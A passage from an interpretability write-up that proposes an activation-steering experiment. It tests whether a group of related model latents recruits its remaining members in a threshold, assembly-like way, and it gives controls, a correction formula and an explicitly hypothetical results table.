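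### A direct test of recruitment

Researchers could test recruitment with tools they already have. Suppose they have used coactivation counts to identify ten latents as a China group, and have used controls to rule out simpler explanations, such as that the latents are pieces of one feature or copies of it at different layers. They would then switch on only a few members of the group, whereas Deng and colleagues steered with whole groups.

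1. Choose neutral texts, such as "The parcel arrived on Tuesday", in which none of the ten latents is active at any layer.
2. At one token and one layer, add the directions of three members, each at its usual strength in texts about China.
3. Before the model generates anything, count how many of the other seven become active in later layers.
4. Repeat this with all 120 possible sets of three, and with cues of other sizes.
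5. Repeat it with sets of three latents from outside the group that are active equally often and equally strongly, and count the same seven members.

The comparison sets should be made of latents, because random directions are too weak a control. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. A push along a random direction might therefore fail to activate anything because the network barely responds to it.

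One also has to subtract activity that comes from overlapping directions. Let $\delta=\sum_i a_i d_i$ be the push, where $d_i$ is the direction of cue member $i$ and $a_i$ its strength. Let $h(\delta)$ be the state at a later layer after the push, and $h(0)$ the state at that layer without it. If $f_j$ is the activity of member $j$ at the later layer and $\theta$ the threshold for counting it as active, the corrected share of the seven is

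$$R=\frac17\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf 1\big[f_j(h(\delta))>\theta\big]-\mathbf 1\big[f_j(h(0)+\delta)>\theta\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second term counts the members that would seem active if the stream had carried the push forward and the layers in between had done nothing with it.

The numbers in this paragraph and the table are invented. Suppose that three China latents activate 6.6 of the other seven on average, and that the push would activate 0.8 of them by overlap alone. Subtracting the overlap leaves 5.8. If unrelated sets of three activate 0.2 after the same correction, the group's own effect is 5.6 members, or 80 per cent of the seven. The table gives results for cues of different sizes, after both corrections.

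| Members in the cue | Members left | Share activated: threshold response | Share activated: proportional response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2% | 15% |
| 2 | 8 | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 7 | 80% | 45% |
| 4 | 6 | 93% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 97% | 75% |

Both columns would show recruitment, but only the threshold response looks like the ignition of a cell assembly. In a proportional response, each cue member adds a similar amount, as it would if the latents had separate, weak links.

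Adding members also makes the total push stronger, so a threshold might reflect the strength of the push rather than the number of members. Three perpendicular directions, each at a strength of 1, have a combined length of about 1.73, so a fair comparison is to push one member at 1.73. If that doesn't activate the rest of the group but pushing three members at 1 does, the network is responding to the combination.

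An average may not reveal a threshold. If 45 per cent of the sets of three activated all seven remaining members and the others activated none, the average would be 45 per cent, the same as in the proportional column. Results for individual sets would distinguish the two cases, just as Dehaene and Naccache look for two separate clusters of responses. They would also show whether a few members cause most of the completion, as in the groups that researchers imprinted in mice.

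A threshold could also come from a circuit in which a single MLP neuron becomes active only when three particular latents are on, and then activates the other seven. In an assembly, the seven should also be able to activate the three. Using every set of three as the cue tests for this, because each latent is then part of the cue in 36 sets and a possible target in the other 84.

A negative result on neutral text would not be enough to rule out completion, because whether an MLP activates the rest of the group can depend on the surrounding text. Researchers could repeat the test on texts about shopping that mention no country, after checking that the China latents are inactive there too.

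The same set-up can test whether the members of a group support each other. Because layers only add to the stream, an experimenter can subtract $\delta$ a few layers after adding it, which removes $\delta$ but keeps whatever the layers added in response. If the three cue latents then switch off and come back on in later layers, the members they activated have probably reactivated them.
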